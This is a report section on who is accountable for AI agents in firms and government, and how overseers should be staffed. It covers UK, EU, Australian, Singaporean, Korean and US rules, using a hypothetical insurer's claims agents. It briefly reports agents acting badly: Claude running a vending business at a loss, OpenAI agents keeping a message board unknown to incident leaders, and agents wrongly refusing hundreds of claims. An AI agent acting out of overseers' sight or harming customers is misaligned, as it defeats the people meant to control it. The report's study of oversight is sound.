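The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, doesn't plan to add regulations for AI and relies on existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime. As Noon explains, regulators consulted on creating a separate responsibility for AI, and the responses went against it. They then confirmed that whoever is accountable for a business area is also accountable for the AI in it. The head of claims at a UK insurer would therefore be accountable for the AI agents that handle claims, even if her job description hadn't changed.

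Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells compliance technology, expects most firms to divide responsibility for an agent among the business, compliance and risk functions. Naming three people can bring back the diffusion of responsibility that naming was supposed to end, unless the firm has decided which of them can stop the agent. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm briefing, advises firms to be able to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. At the insurer, these would be the monitor and the owner.

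In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. An FCA official had told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some of the poor examples involved firms that had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it, which left no clear way to challenge a decision when risks emerged. One lawyer complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

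A further FCA statement on 24 November dealt specifically with agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks, provide effective oversight, and ensure staff can escalate problems. They remain responsible even when another company supplies the agent. Firms must also be able to show that they can control the risks "in real time and in stress situations". That wording would cover the morning after a hailstorm, but the head of claims still couldn't tell from it whether reviewing one payment in ten is enough.

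Few firms have tested how the regime works with agents that act alone. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of the survey's respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or expected to use agents for tasks such as approving customer outcomes or starting payments, so an insurer whose agents pay claims would be unusual.

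The regime may become harder to apply as that changes. Freshfields (2026) reports that the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA commissioned, found the existing framework a strong foundation but expected autonomous systems to increasingly strain it. According to Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rules work well enough while a person operates the AI or makes the decisions, but become harder to apply when people merely approve what the AI proposes.

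### Blame without control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more basic problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control what it did. But a machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote, and its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it does. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would then be unjust, so society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

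One reply is that the owner can answer for deploying the agents, deciding what they could pay and keeping them running, even if she couldn't predict each act. UK regulators take a similar view of managers and their staff. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves and already allows for delegation and complex technology. This reply covers most ordinary failures, such as a claims agent paying a forged invoice, because somebody could have foreseen that they might happen. It doesn't cover failures that no reasonable person would have thought to guard against.

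The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that, in those cases, a person of high enough standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. They were writing about military robots, but a named owner is much the same idea. The owner's agreement ensures that somebody will explain a failure and put it right, but it doesn't show that she deserves punishment for it. An employee who would lose her job by refusing also hasn't agreed very freely.

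In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish raises a different worry, that blame will fall on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which the public focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

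In the clearest case since then, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road, and federal investigators named this as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's weak safety management and its lack of measures against operator complacency. Uber had cut its crews from two operators per car to one a few months earlier. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

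Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But her employer had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed a lapse. Wilczek describes a milder version in offices, where employees click through long queues of unexplained recommendations and take the blame for choices they couldn't realistically challenge.

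In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He thinks requiring it anyway makes things worse, because an official can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review that case before going ahead.

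Green's first point fits the experiments on people approving agents' actions, in which most testers let a dangerous command through. But his criticism applies mainly to people who check individual decisions. An owner who can refuse to deploy a system is closer to what Green proposes, if she asks for evidence before signing. If she can't refuse, her name makes a flawed system look more trustworthy than it is, just as a reviewer's approval does.

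A named owner can also protect the people below her, because blame for a failure otherwise tends to fall on whoever was on duty. Elish's argument is partly a reason to name someone more senior. But seniority isn't enough, because a head of claims who learns about the agents from a quarterly slide may have no more control over them than the night monitor does.

### When it is fair to hold the owner responsible

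Matthias and his critics largely agree that blame requires some knowledge and some control. In an organisation, both depend on what the employer provides, so one can list what an owner must have before anyone can fairly punish her for a failure.

The named person has to know what the system does or be able to find out with reasonable effort. If only actual knowledge counted, she could avoid responsibility by never asking, as some bankers did before 2008. Abarca didn't know that the supplier's assurance was unsound, but it was his job to check.

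Information doesn't help an owner who has no time to read it. If the head of claims is the named owner of 12 systems and has six hours a week for all of them, she has half an hour a week for each. That might be enough to oversee software that sorts post, but not 40 agents that pay claims.

The owner must also be competent to judge what she reads. She has to understand the claims and have access to someone independent who can explain the software, but she needn't be able to build a model. An owner who depends entirely on the developer's explanation will probably approve whatever the developer recommends.

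Then she needs the authority to stop the system, including at weekends and when the developer or the sales director objects. Care coordinators lacked this kind of authority and answered for plans that other people could block. Formal authority isn't enough if she has to ask an engineer to suspend the agents and no engineer is on call on Saturday.

Finally, the employer has to protect her when she uses that authority. Stopping the agents causes an immediate and visible loss, while the harm she prevents may never show up in any report. If she loses her bonus after a pause that proves unnecessary, she will wait for more proof next time. The insurer should therefore judge a pause by what she knew when she ordered it.

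An owner who lacks the time or authority to do the job has one remaining duty, to tell her superiors in writing. If they refuse to provide what she lacks, they become responsible for any failures that result. Otherwise, a company could protect its executives by appointing owners too weak to be blamed.

### The weekend the agents refused everyone

Suppose the insurer has named its head of claims as the accountable owner. At 5 p.m. one Friday, the product manager rewrites the rule requiring a second repair estimate for expensive claims and accidentally drops the word "expensive". The 40 agents then refuse every claim with only one estimate. By 9 a.m. on Monday they have refused 600 of the 1,000 open claims, compared with about 20 on a normal weekend.

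The monitors noticed nothing unusual because their software flags suspicious payments, and a refusal involves no payment. The agents didn't ask for help either, because their instructions were clear.

Some of the owner's duties on Monday don't depend on whether she was at fault. She has to suspend the agents, find the cause, reopen the claims and make sure customers hear from the insurer before they pay for repairs themselves. Checking the 600 claims would take 100 hours if an adjuster spent 10 minutes on each. The insurer owes the customers their money whoever made the mistake, so Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't leave them without compensation. Having a named owner already helps here, because nobody has to spend Monday morning deciding who is in charge.

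Whether she deserves blame depends on what happened before Friday. She could have known that nobody was counting refusals, even though she couldn't have known about the missing word. The agents normally refuse about one claim every three hours, but that weekend they refused more than nine an hour. An alert set at five an hour would probably have gone off on Friday evening, after fewer than ten refusals. It is fair to hold her responsible for the omission if she approved a monitoring plan that covered only payments and had the time and expertise to see what was missing. She is also responsible for letting one person change the instructions for all 40 agents on a Friday afternoon without a test.

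But if she asked in June for a count of refusals and the finance director turned it down to save money, it would be unfair to punish her for not having one, and the finance director should have to explain the decision. If she learned of the refusals on Saturday but needed approval from an executive who didn't answer the phone, whoever designed the approval rule is to blame for the delay.

A UK regulator would ask similar questions. UK rules forbid insurers to reject claims unreasonably, so the insurer would almost certainly be in breach, and claims are the owner's responsibility. The case against her would depend on whether she took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Aveni suggests that a manager keep a written deployment decision, test results, alert thresholds, a log of each agent's actions and a procedure for intervening. This file would show whether she had thought about wrongful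 refusals. It could also become a substitute for thinking about them, as care plans did for some mental health staff, so an investigator should check whether anyone ever used the intervention procedure.

The weekend monitors dealt with every alert they received, so blaming them would make them a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a failure they had little control over. The product manager made the mistake and should answer for it. But people often leave out words by accident, and dismissing her would not stop the next person from doing the same.

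Protection would have mattered if a customer had complained at noon on Saturday and a monitor had phoned the owner. With only one complaint, the owner couldn't have been sure that anything was wrong. A needless pause would have kept some customers waiting until Monday for a decision. Waiting until Monday morning for proof would have meant about 420 more refusals.

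## Which laws and policies require a named person for an AI system?

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, the head of claims is accountable for the agents because she is accountable for claims. Laws and policies on AI itself vary much more. Some require an organisation to put someone in charge of overseeing a system but not to record who, while others require the person's name in a register or on a website. After a failure like the weekend of wrongful refusals, an outsider can check who was in charge only if someone recorded the name beforehand.

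### Whom the EU requires, and from when

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one in their work. Its oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit decisions and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices.

The insurer's agents are probably not high-risk, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not motor and household claims. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. So EU law may not require an overseer for an agent that pays insurance claims, though it will require one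 for a program that scores job applicants.

Suppose the company also sells health insurance in the EU and has agents that set the price of each policy. Those agents would be high-risk, and their provider would have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override or reverse that output, and understand the system's limits well enough to spot unexpected behaviour. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias. If the insurer built the agents itself on a rented model, it would probably be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

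The European Commission's *Article 26* would require the insurer, as deployer, to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The insurer would also have to monitor the agents, keep their logs for at least six months, and suspend the agents if it had reason to think they presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties are closer to a monitor's than an owner's. The insurer could assign five monitors on rotating shifts with nobody above them, and the Act doesn't specify who would decide on a suspension.

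None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because many of the technical standards weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), stand-alone systems such as the pricing agents must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that are part of regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on staff training. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure it. This duty also applies to systems that aren't high-risk, so it would cover the staff who run the 40 claims agents.

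### Whether Article 26 requires a recorded name

Some compliance guides present a recorded name as a requirement of Article 26. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, summarises the duty as "Human oversight by named persons". Applied Operations Protocols' *Deployer Obligations Apply* lists a "named oversight roster" among the documents deployers should produce.

The text of the article doesn't support this. "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company, and doesn't imply that anyone records a name. The Omnibus left the wording unchanged, as the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's recommended oversight measures.

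A rule about logs may cause some of the confusion. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide, lists the identity of the people involved in oversight as something every high-risk system must log. But the European Commission's *Article 12* limits that requirement to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

The EU's database of high-risk systems doesn't record overseers' names either. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to enter their contact details and those of anyone who files the entry for them. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems must register too. Statewatch's *Annex II* lists the five items in a deployer's entry, including contact details for the deployer and for the person who submits the information, who could be an outside lawyer unfamiliar with the system.

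A roster is still a good idea. Suppose a regulator asks in 2028 who could have stopped the pricing agents on the night of 3 March, and what training that person had. Without a roster, the insurer would have to work out the answer from old shift plans and emails, and might be unable to prove it had assigned anyone. Other laws may require a name, since Article 26 leaves a deployer's other legal obligations in place. But a customer can't rely on Article 26 to find out who was overseeing the agent that raised her premium.

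### Two people for each biometric match

The Act's oversight rules set a minimum number of people only for systems that identify someone remotely from a face or another physical feature. The deployer can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the system's logs must identify them. They may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

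This rule sets the number of people who check each match, so it isn't a staffing ratio for systems. Suppose a casino uses cameras to look for banned gamblers and gets 60 possible matches a day. If two people each spend 2 minutes checking every match, the checks take four hours of staff time a day, whether the casino has ten cameras or 500.

The benefit of the second check depends on the two people working "separately". Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, both confirm only one false match in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the casino still acts on one false match in five and has paid for twice the work. Independent checks also reject more correct matches. If each checker mistakenly rejects 5% of them, the casino loses almost 10%.

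The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The second check could therefore be missing in cases where a false match leads to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Responsibility inside the companies that build models

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the one the insurer rents. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and not to the systems that run on those models.

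Companies that sign the code commit to defining who is responsible for managing systemic risk at each level of the organisation, and to giving those people adequate resources. The code separates responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and independently checking that the arrangements work. It suggests, for example, that a board committee could oversee the risk and a head of research could own it. It doesn't require companies to publish anyone's name or employ a set number of people. METR (2025) offers a sample safety framework that companies can copy, which includes a part on defining responsibilities.

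Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused to sign. They also found little in the code about overseeing agents: it treats loss of control as a systemic risk but doesn't discuss emergency stops or specific oversight procedures. The commitment assures the insurer, at most, that somebody at the developer is responsible for the model's largest risks, but it doesn't give the head of claims anyone to phone on a Saturday if a model update has made the agents refuse valid claims.

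### Australia's register of owners

Australia's federal government comes closer to requiring an accountable owner. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It applies to federal departments and many other federal bodies, with some exceptions, but not to private companies.

Every use of AI within the policy's scope must have an "accountable use case owner". The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountability* makes the owner responsible for assessing the system's impact, repeating the assessment when necessary, and monitoring and evaluating the system. Each agency records the owner's name and email address in an internal register, along with a description of the system and its risk ratings. The agency must share the register with the DTA every six months, but the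 standard doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Each agency also has one or more accountable officials, who answer for how the whole agency applies the policy. They must tell the DTA about any new high-risk use, although this doesn't prevent the agency from going ahead.

A benefits agency that ran 40 copies of a claims agent for two programmes would probably register two use cases, and so need two owners. It would still have to keep their names up to date. If owners stay in their posts for three years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, about 15% will have left by the time the agency next shares the register.

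Records of accountable officials can fall out of date, as the Digital Transformation Agency's public statement shows. The statement originally named the agency's chief technology officer and chief operating officer as its accountable officials, and later listed an AI branch manager in place of the chief technology officer. But in May 2026 it still assigned some duties to "the CTO", so a reader couldn't tell whether the branch manager had taken them over.

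The standard lets an owner delegate her actions to other suitable staff, and she can still be the one accountable person. For example, a manager can ask an analyst to write the impact assessment and still be responsible for anything it leaves out.

Agencies may also split the role, for example between a business area and a technology area, and the DTA recommends that they consider doing so. Suppose the benefits agency registers a programme manager and an engineering manager as owners of the same agents. A change to the instructions then makes the agents refuse almost everyone. The programme manager assumes the software has a fault, the engineering manager assumes the agents are applying a new policy, and each waits for the other to act.

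There is a good argument for sharing the role, because few people understand both benefits law and AI software. A single owner may have to rely on someone else's word for half of her responsibilities, as TSB's chief information officer relied on his supplier's. An agency could address both problems by recording what each owner is responsible for and letting either stop the system without the other's consent.

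The standard doesn't require either step. It also doesn't expressly give an owner, even a sole owner, the power to stop a system. Agencies have to provide that power themselves, and until they do, the register may list people whom it would be unfair to blame.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which reached version 1.5 in May 2026, suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for; product teams build, test and monitor them; cybersecurity teams look for weaknesses; and users report problems. The framework doesn't call for one person to be responsible for the whole system, though an organisation can add one, as PwC's Singapore office has done.

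IMDA also recommends giving each agent a unique identity linked to whoever is accountable for it, which can be a department or a supervising agent rather than a person. At the insurer, the sub-agent that reads garage invoices could be linked to a claims agent, and the claims agent to "Claims Department", with no person named.

As a rule of thumb under the framework, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the organisation should record who delegated what. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

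The credential covers only one payroll cycle. Expiring that often would also solve the insurer's problem of agents that go on paying under a limit set by a manager who has left. If the payment limit expired every month, her successor would have to renew it and would probably look at it first. In Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's examples, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can last for a whole project, and the person who gave it may have changed jobs before the project ends.

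IMDA suggests checking overseers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's action. A low override rate may be a sign that they are approving by reflex, but it doesn't prove it, and neither does Claude Code's 97% approval rate. Setting a target for overrides could make oversight worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless requests.

IMDA also suggests tracking how long reviewers take. A 1,500-word claim file takes 6 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it after 10 seconds hasn't read it. Taking 6 minutes is only weak evidence that she did read it, since she may have spent 5 of them on the phone. IMDA also recommends short, clear approval requests, which an attentive reviewer can judge quickly, so the insurer would need a different time threshold for each type of request.

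IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it, which directly affects night staffing. An insurer that follows this advice will keep some customers waiting when its monitor is off sick, but its agents won't make large payments without approval.

### South Korea, US agencies and US brokers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to have people manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions. The government's late-2025 draft of the implementing decree would require companies to post those people's names and contact details on their websites. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

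If an AI system refuses someone a loan, a published name gives them a person to contact. But the duty is to name the person who supervises the system, who may not be able to change or stop it. A company could name a junior monitor and leave her to deal with angry customers while the executive who approved the system stayed anonymous. This is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures.

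Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires each US federal agency to have a chief AI officer, but doesn't require a named owner for each AI system. For "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output is the main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, the agency must train operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. The chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use but must justify the waiver in writing and report it, so an agency's records may identify who granted a waiver more clearly than who oversees the system.

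The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing rules to AI. Rule 3110 requires a firm to designate a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, for each type of business it conducts. The firm must also keep an internal record of its supervisors' names and the dates when each was responsible, and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. The assignment requirement doesn't literally cover AI agents, since they aren't registered employees, but an agent that handles customers' orders belongs to a line of business that already has a named supervisor. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval and suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop.

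### What the rules have in common

| Rule | Who must be designated | For what unit | Powers | Name recorded or published | Number set | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent overseers | High-risk system | Override and stop | Not required | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | People who verify a match | Biometric match | Withhold confirmation | Identity in the system's logs | At least two per match | Applies from December 2027 |
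| EU code of practice | Suitable positions at each level | Provider of the most capable models | Manage systemic risk | Not required | None | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
| Australian government policy | Accountable use case owner | Use case | Assess and monitor | In a register shared within government | None | In force for federal bodies |
| Singapore's framework | Several teams | Organisation and agent | Vary by team | Agent's identity may lead to a department | None | Voluntary |
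| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Person who manages and supervises | High-impact AI | Not specified in detail | On the company's website, under the draft decree | None | In force, with fines delayed |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Chief AI officer | Agency | Waive requirements | Agency identifies the officer | One per agency | In force for federal agencies |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Registered principal | Type of business | Supervise | In an internal record | None for AI agents | In force for brokerage firms |

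None of these rules sets a ratio of overseers to AI systems, and no other AI-specific law appears to. The EU's two-person rule sets the number of people per decision, and the American memorandum requires one chief AI officer per agency, however many systems the agency runs. Ratios exist only in industry-specific rules, such as China's limit of three driverless taxis per remote safety officer.

A contract or manual could still set a staffing ratio for a deployer. The EU AI Act requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions called for one overseer for every 20 agents, a deployer that used one for every 200 would struggle to show that it had followed them, though it could argue that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. Providers also have a reason not to write such instructions, because a product that needs fewer people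 is easier to sell.

### Whether oversight duties suit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's oversight duties fit agents badly because the duties depend on a kind of control that is hard to achieve in practice. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand what a system is doing, step in, and stop it safely. But agents can act faster than a person can follow, start sub-agents, and reach decisions in ways that nobody fully understands.

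They also doubt that two standard safety measures will work. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, but those events are hard to specify in advance for an agent that faces new situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible after an agent does something irreversible, such as sending a customer's medical records to the wrong address. Closer oversight also adds costs and removes some of the independence that makes an agent worth using.

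In one of their examples, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A later version, with a second AI agent acting as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A stop button would have been of limited use against the discounts, because each loss was small and the total became clear only when somebody added them up.

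Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to carry out those measures. Article 26 does require deployers to assign competent people, monitor the system, and suspend it if a risk appears. Deployers are closest to what the agent does, so a weak duty on them could undermine the providers' design work.

This reading is open to question. Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the provider's instructions, and it mentions their freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures. That wording suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to implement those measures. But a deployer facing a fine would argue otherwise, and no court has yet had to decide the question.

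EU regulators would probably say that Article 14 doesn't require a person to follow every step. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider could combine payment limits, automated alerts and human approval of the most serious actions. A person can also press a stop button when something unexpected happens. Stopping in a safe state requires the system to prevent further harm, but not to undo everything it has done. If people still can't effectively oversee a high-risk agent with these measures, its provider has to redesign it or keep it off the market.

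This answers the complaint about cost well, because agents must lose some independence if they are used for decisions that can seriously harm people. It answers the complaint about speed only if the developer actually slows or restricts the agent. In most cases, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance, without an outside check before the product goes on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that companies that build agents often depend on a model developer for information about the model's behavior. A provider may therefore be unable to explain the system's limits to the people who oversee it.

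The regulators' reply also doesn't settle how many overseers a deployer needs, but the words "necessary support" in Article 26 could help. If the insurer had 40 pricing agents that needed help as often as its claims agents do, they would keep at least four monitors busy. A regulator could argue that a monitor working alone lacks the necessary support, however well trained she is, and use the insurer's logs to prove it.

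## How should oversight work be divided among owners, monitors and responders?

However much support the insurer gives its night monitor, she can't do all the oversight alone. She can't watch the agents, trace a bad payment through the logs, decide whether agents should handle flood claims at all, and also check her own work. These jobs should be divided among an accountable owner, a team of monitors, responders and an independent reviewer. Little guidance has been published on how to divide them. In *What affordable oversight looks like*, an essay for the consultancy Boost about government agencies that use agents, Donaldson points out that nobody has yet described who watches the agents, what those people can see or what they can stop.

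### The four jobs

| Role | What they receive | What they decide | Authority to stop | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Test results, error and refusal rates, proposed changes | Whether to use the agents, for what, with what limits and how many staff | Can stop the whole use case and approve a restart | Signs without looking, or leaves and stays on the register |
| Monitor | Alerts, requests for approval, notes from the last shift | Whether to approve, refuse or escalate | Can suspend any agent at once | Approves by reflex, or watches the wrong thing |
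| Responder | Escalated problems, full logs, technical access | What went wrong and how to repair it | Can suspend all agents and revoke their credentials | Fixes the symptom and lets the agents carry on |
| Independent reviewer | Random samples, complete records, results of planted errors | Whether the other three are doing their jobs | Can take a request for a pause to the board | Grows too close to the team, or writes reports that nobody reads |

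Suppose a monitor at the insurer sees four payments in an hour to one new bank account. She suspends the agents that sent them and calls the responder. The responder finds that the agents accept invoices on a forged letterhead, then blocks the account and asks the bank to return the money. The owner decides when the agents can resume and with what payment limit. A month later, the reviewer plants invoices with a similar letterhead to check whether the repair worked.

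Many people should be able to stop the agents but few should be able to restart them, because a needless stop makes some customers wait, while a premature restart can repeat the original harm. Before the July attack, OpenAI restarted its tests while the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' message board. The insurer could require the responder's explanation and the owner's approval before any restart.

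A small organisation will want to combine some of these jobs. If the only monitor on duty also repairs faults, nobody watches the other agents while she is fixing one. An owner who reviews her own system is judging her own decisions. A safer combination is for one person to own one system and independently review another, as long as two owners don't simply review each other.

### How PwC Singapore divides the work

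PwC's Singapore office uses three agents to draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. According to IMDA, a use case owner confirms that the application meets a legitimate business need. The owner also remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls, such as which data the agents may use. The office's development team, the AI Factory, builds and maintains the application and manages changes to the underlying model. The employees who asked for a draft check and approve it before anyone relies on it.

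PwC has a clear owner, and the AI Factory would presumably act as the responder. PwC has no monitor on shift and doesn't need one, because a draft can wait until morning for someone to read it. The insurer can't go without a monitor unless its payments also wait.

PwC's published allocation doesn't specify who can switch the application off or who checks whether employees read the drafts they approve, though the firm's wider governance rules may cover both. The technology risk team would be an awkward choice for the second task, since it would be assessing controls it had recommended.

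### One monitor per claim or a shared caseload

The insurer can assign each claim to one monitor or have the whole team share the claims. A monitor who has followed a disputed flood claim for three weeks remembers that the customer has already sent two different estimates, and the customer knows whom to call. But the agent can act on her claims at any hour, and if she works 32 hours a week, she is absent for 81% of that time.

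When monitors share a caseload, someone is always on duty, and the next monitor may notice an error that the last one missed. Sharing also makes it easier to compare monitors. IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. A monitor who approves far more requests than her colleagues may be careless or may just have easier cases, and the second explanation is less likely when everyone draws from the same queue.

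The main weakness of sharing oversight work is that each person feels less responsible for it. Research on services for homeless people found no significant difference between shared and individual caseloads, so it doesn't settle the choice.

The insurer can get most of both benefits by naming one owner for each use case and putting a shared team on duty under her. Customers and regulators then know who is responsible, and the team covers the hours when the owner is asleep. To prevent monitors from leaving problems for one another, the insurer can require whoever opens an alert to keep it until she closes it or a named colleague accepts it. For the 50 or so claims with large payments to new bank accounts, it can also assign an individual monitor and make the agent wait until that monitor's next shift before paying.

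### How many people it takes to cover every hour

One post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees before any allowance for absence. If each person is available for 80% of her paid time, instead of the 85% assumed earlier, it takes 4.2/0.8 = 5.25. The number of monitors on the payroll is then

posts on duty × 168 / (40 × 0.8)

The ratio that allowed for agents waiting in a queue was five agents per monitor. At that ratio, the insurer needs eight posts and 42 people for its 40 agents.

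Suppose instead that the insurer routes all its high-risk claims to eight agents, and assigns one monitor to every four of those agents and one monitor to the other 32.

| Arrangement | Posts on duty | Monitors on the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 agents at 1:5 | 8 | 42 |
| 8 high-risk agents at 1:4 and 32 low-risk agents at 1:32 | 3 | About 16 |
| The same, with the high-risk agents paused for eight hours a night | 3, falling to 1 at night | About 12 |

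Sorting the agents by risk reduces the number of jobs needed by 26, but only if the 32 low-risk agents need very little attention. If each intervention still takes 3 minutes and the monitor is to be busy at most 70% of the time, each agent has to work acceptably for about two and a quarter hours between interventions, five times the 27 minutes assumed so far. The insurer would have to check a sample of the agents' work to establish that they can do this.

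The saving also depends on sorting claims correctly and re-sorting them when they change. If a driver who claimed for a dented bumper later reports a neck injury, the insurer has to move the claim to a high-risk agent. The payment system should also block any large payment from the other 32 agents. If four more agents turn out to need close watching, the insurer needs a fourth post and about 21 monitors.

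Having fewer monitors also means longer waits when many agents need help at once. If every agent needed help at the same time, the last would wait 12 minutes with eight monitors on duty. With three, the last of the low-risk agents would wait 93 minutes. The insurer could accept this for agents that hold their payments while they wait, but not for agents that continue to make them.

The other roles take far less time. Suppose that each week responders handle ten problems at 3 hours each, the owners of the two use cases spend half a day each, and the reviewer reads 100 closed claims at 10 minutes each. That comes to about 55 hours a week, or the work of 1.7 people. A responder has to be reachable at any hour, so perhaps six engineers would take turns being on call for a week alongside their usual work.

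### Deciding what counts as high risk

Canada's federal government sorts automated decision systems into four levels, from little impact to very high impact, based partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before using a system, and to update them if the system's functions or scope change. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to Donaldson.

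The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* states that systems at levels 2 to 4 must undergo peer review and that people must be more involved in decisions as the level rises. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* states that meeting these requirements doesn't change a system's level, so a department can't hire extra reviewers, claim that the system has become low-risk, and then remove the reviewers.

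Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This scoring rule is less sensible, because for a question about risk it could reward a department for not finding out. An insurer that copied the scheme should score an unknown answer as high risk until someone has checked.

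Donaldson cites Canada to argue that organisations should set the level of oversight for each class of decision. Otherwise they must watch everything a system does as closely as the riskiest thing it might do. Canada's assessment gives one level to each system, but the argument is still good. The insurer could have let its agents pay for windscreens by themselves but required a person to make any decision to refuse a claim. The first few proposed refusals would then have reached a monitor on Friday evening, and the agents couldn't have refused 600 customers over the weekend.

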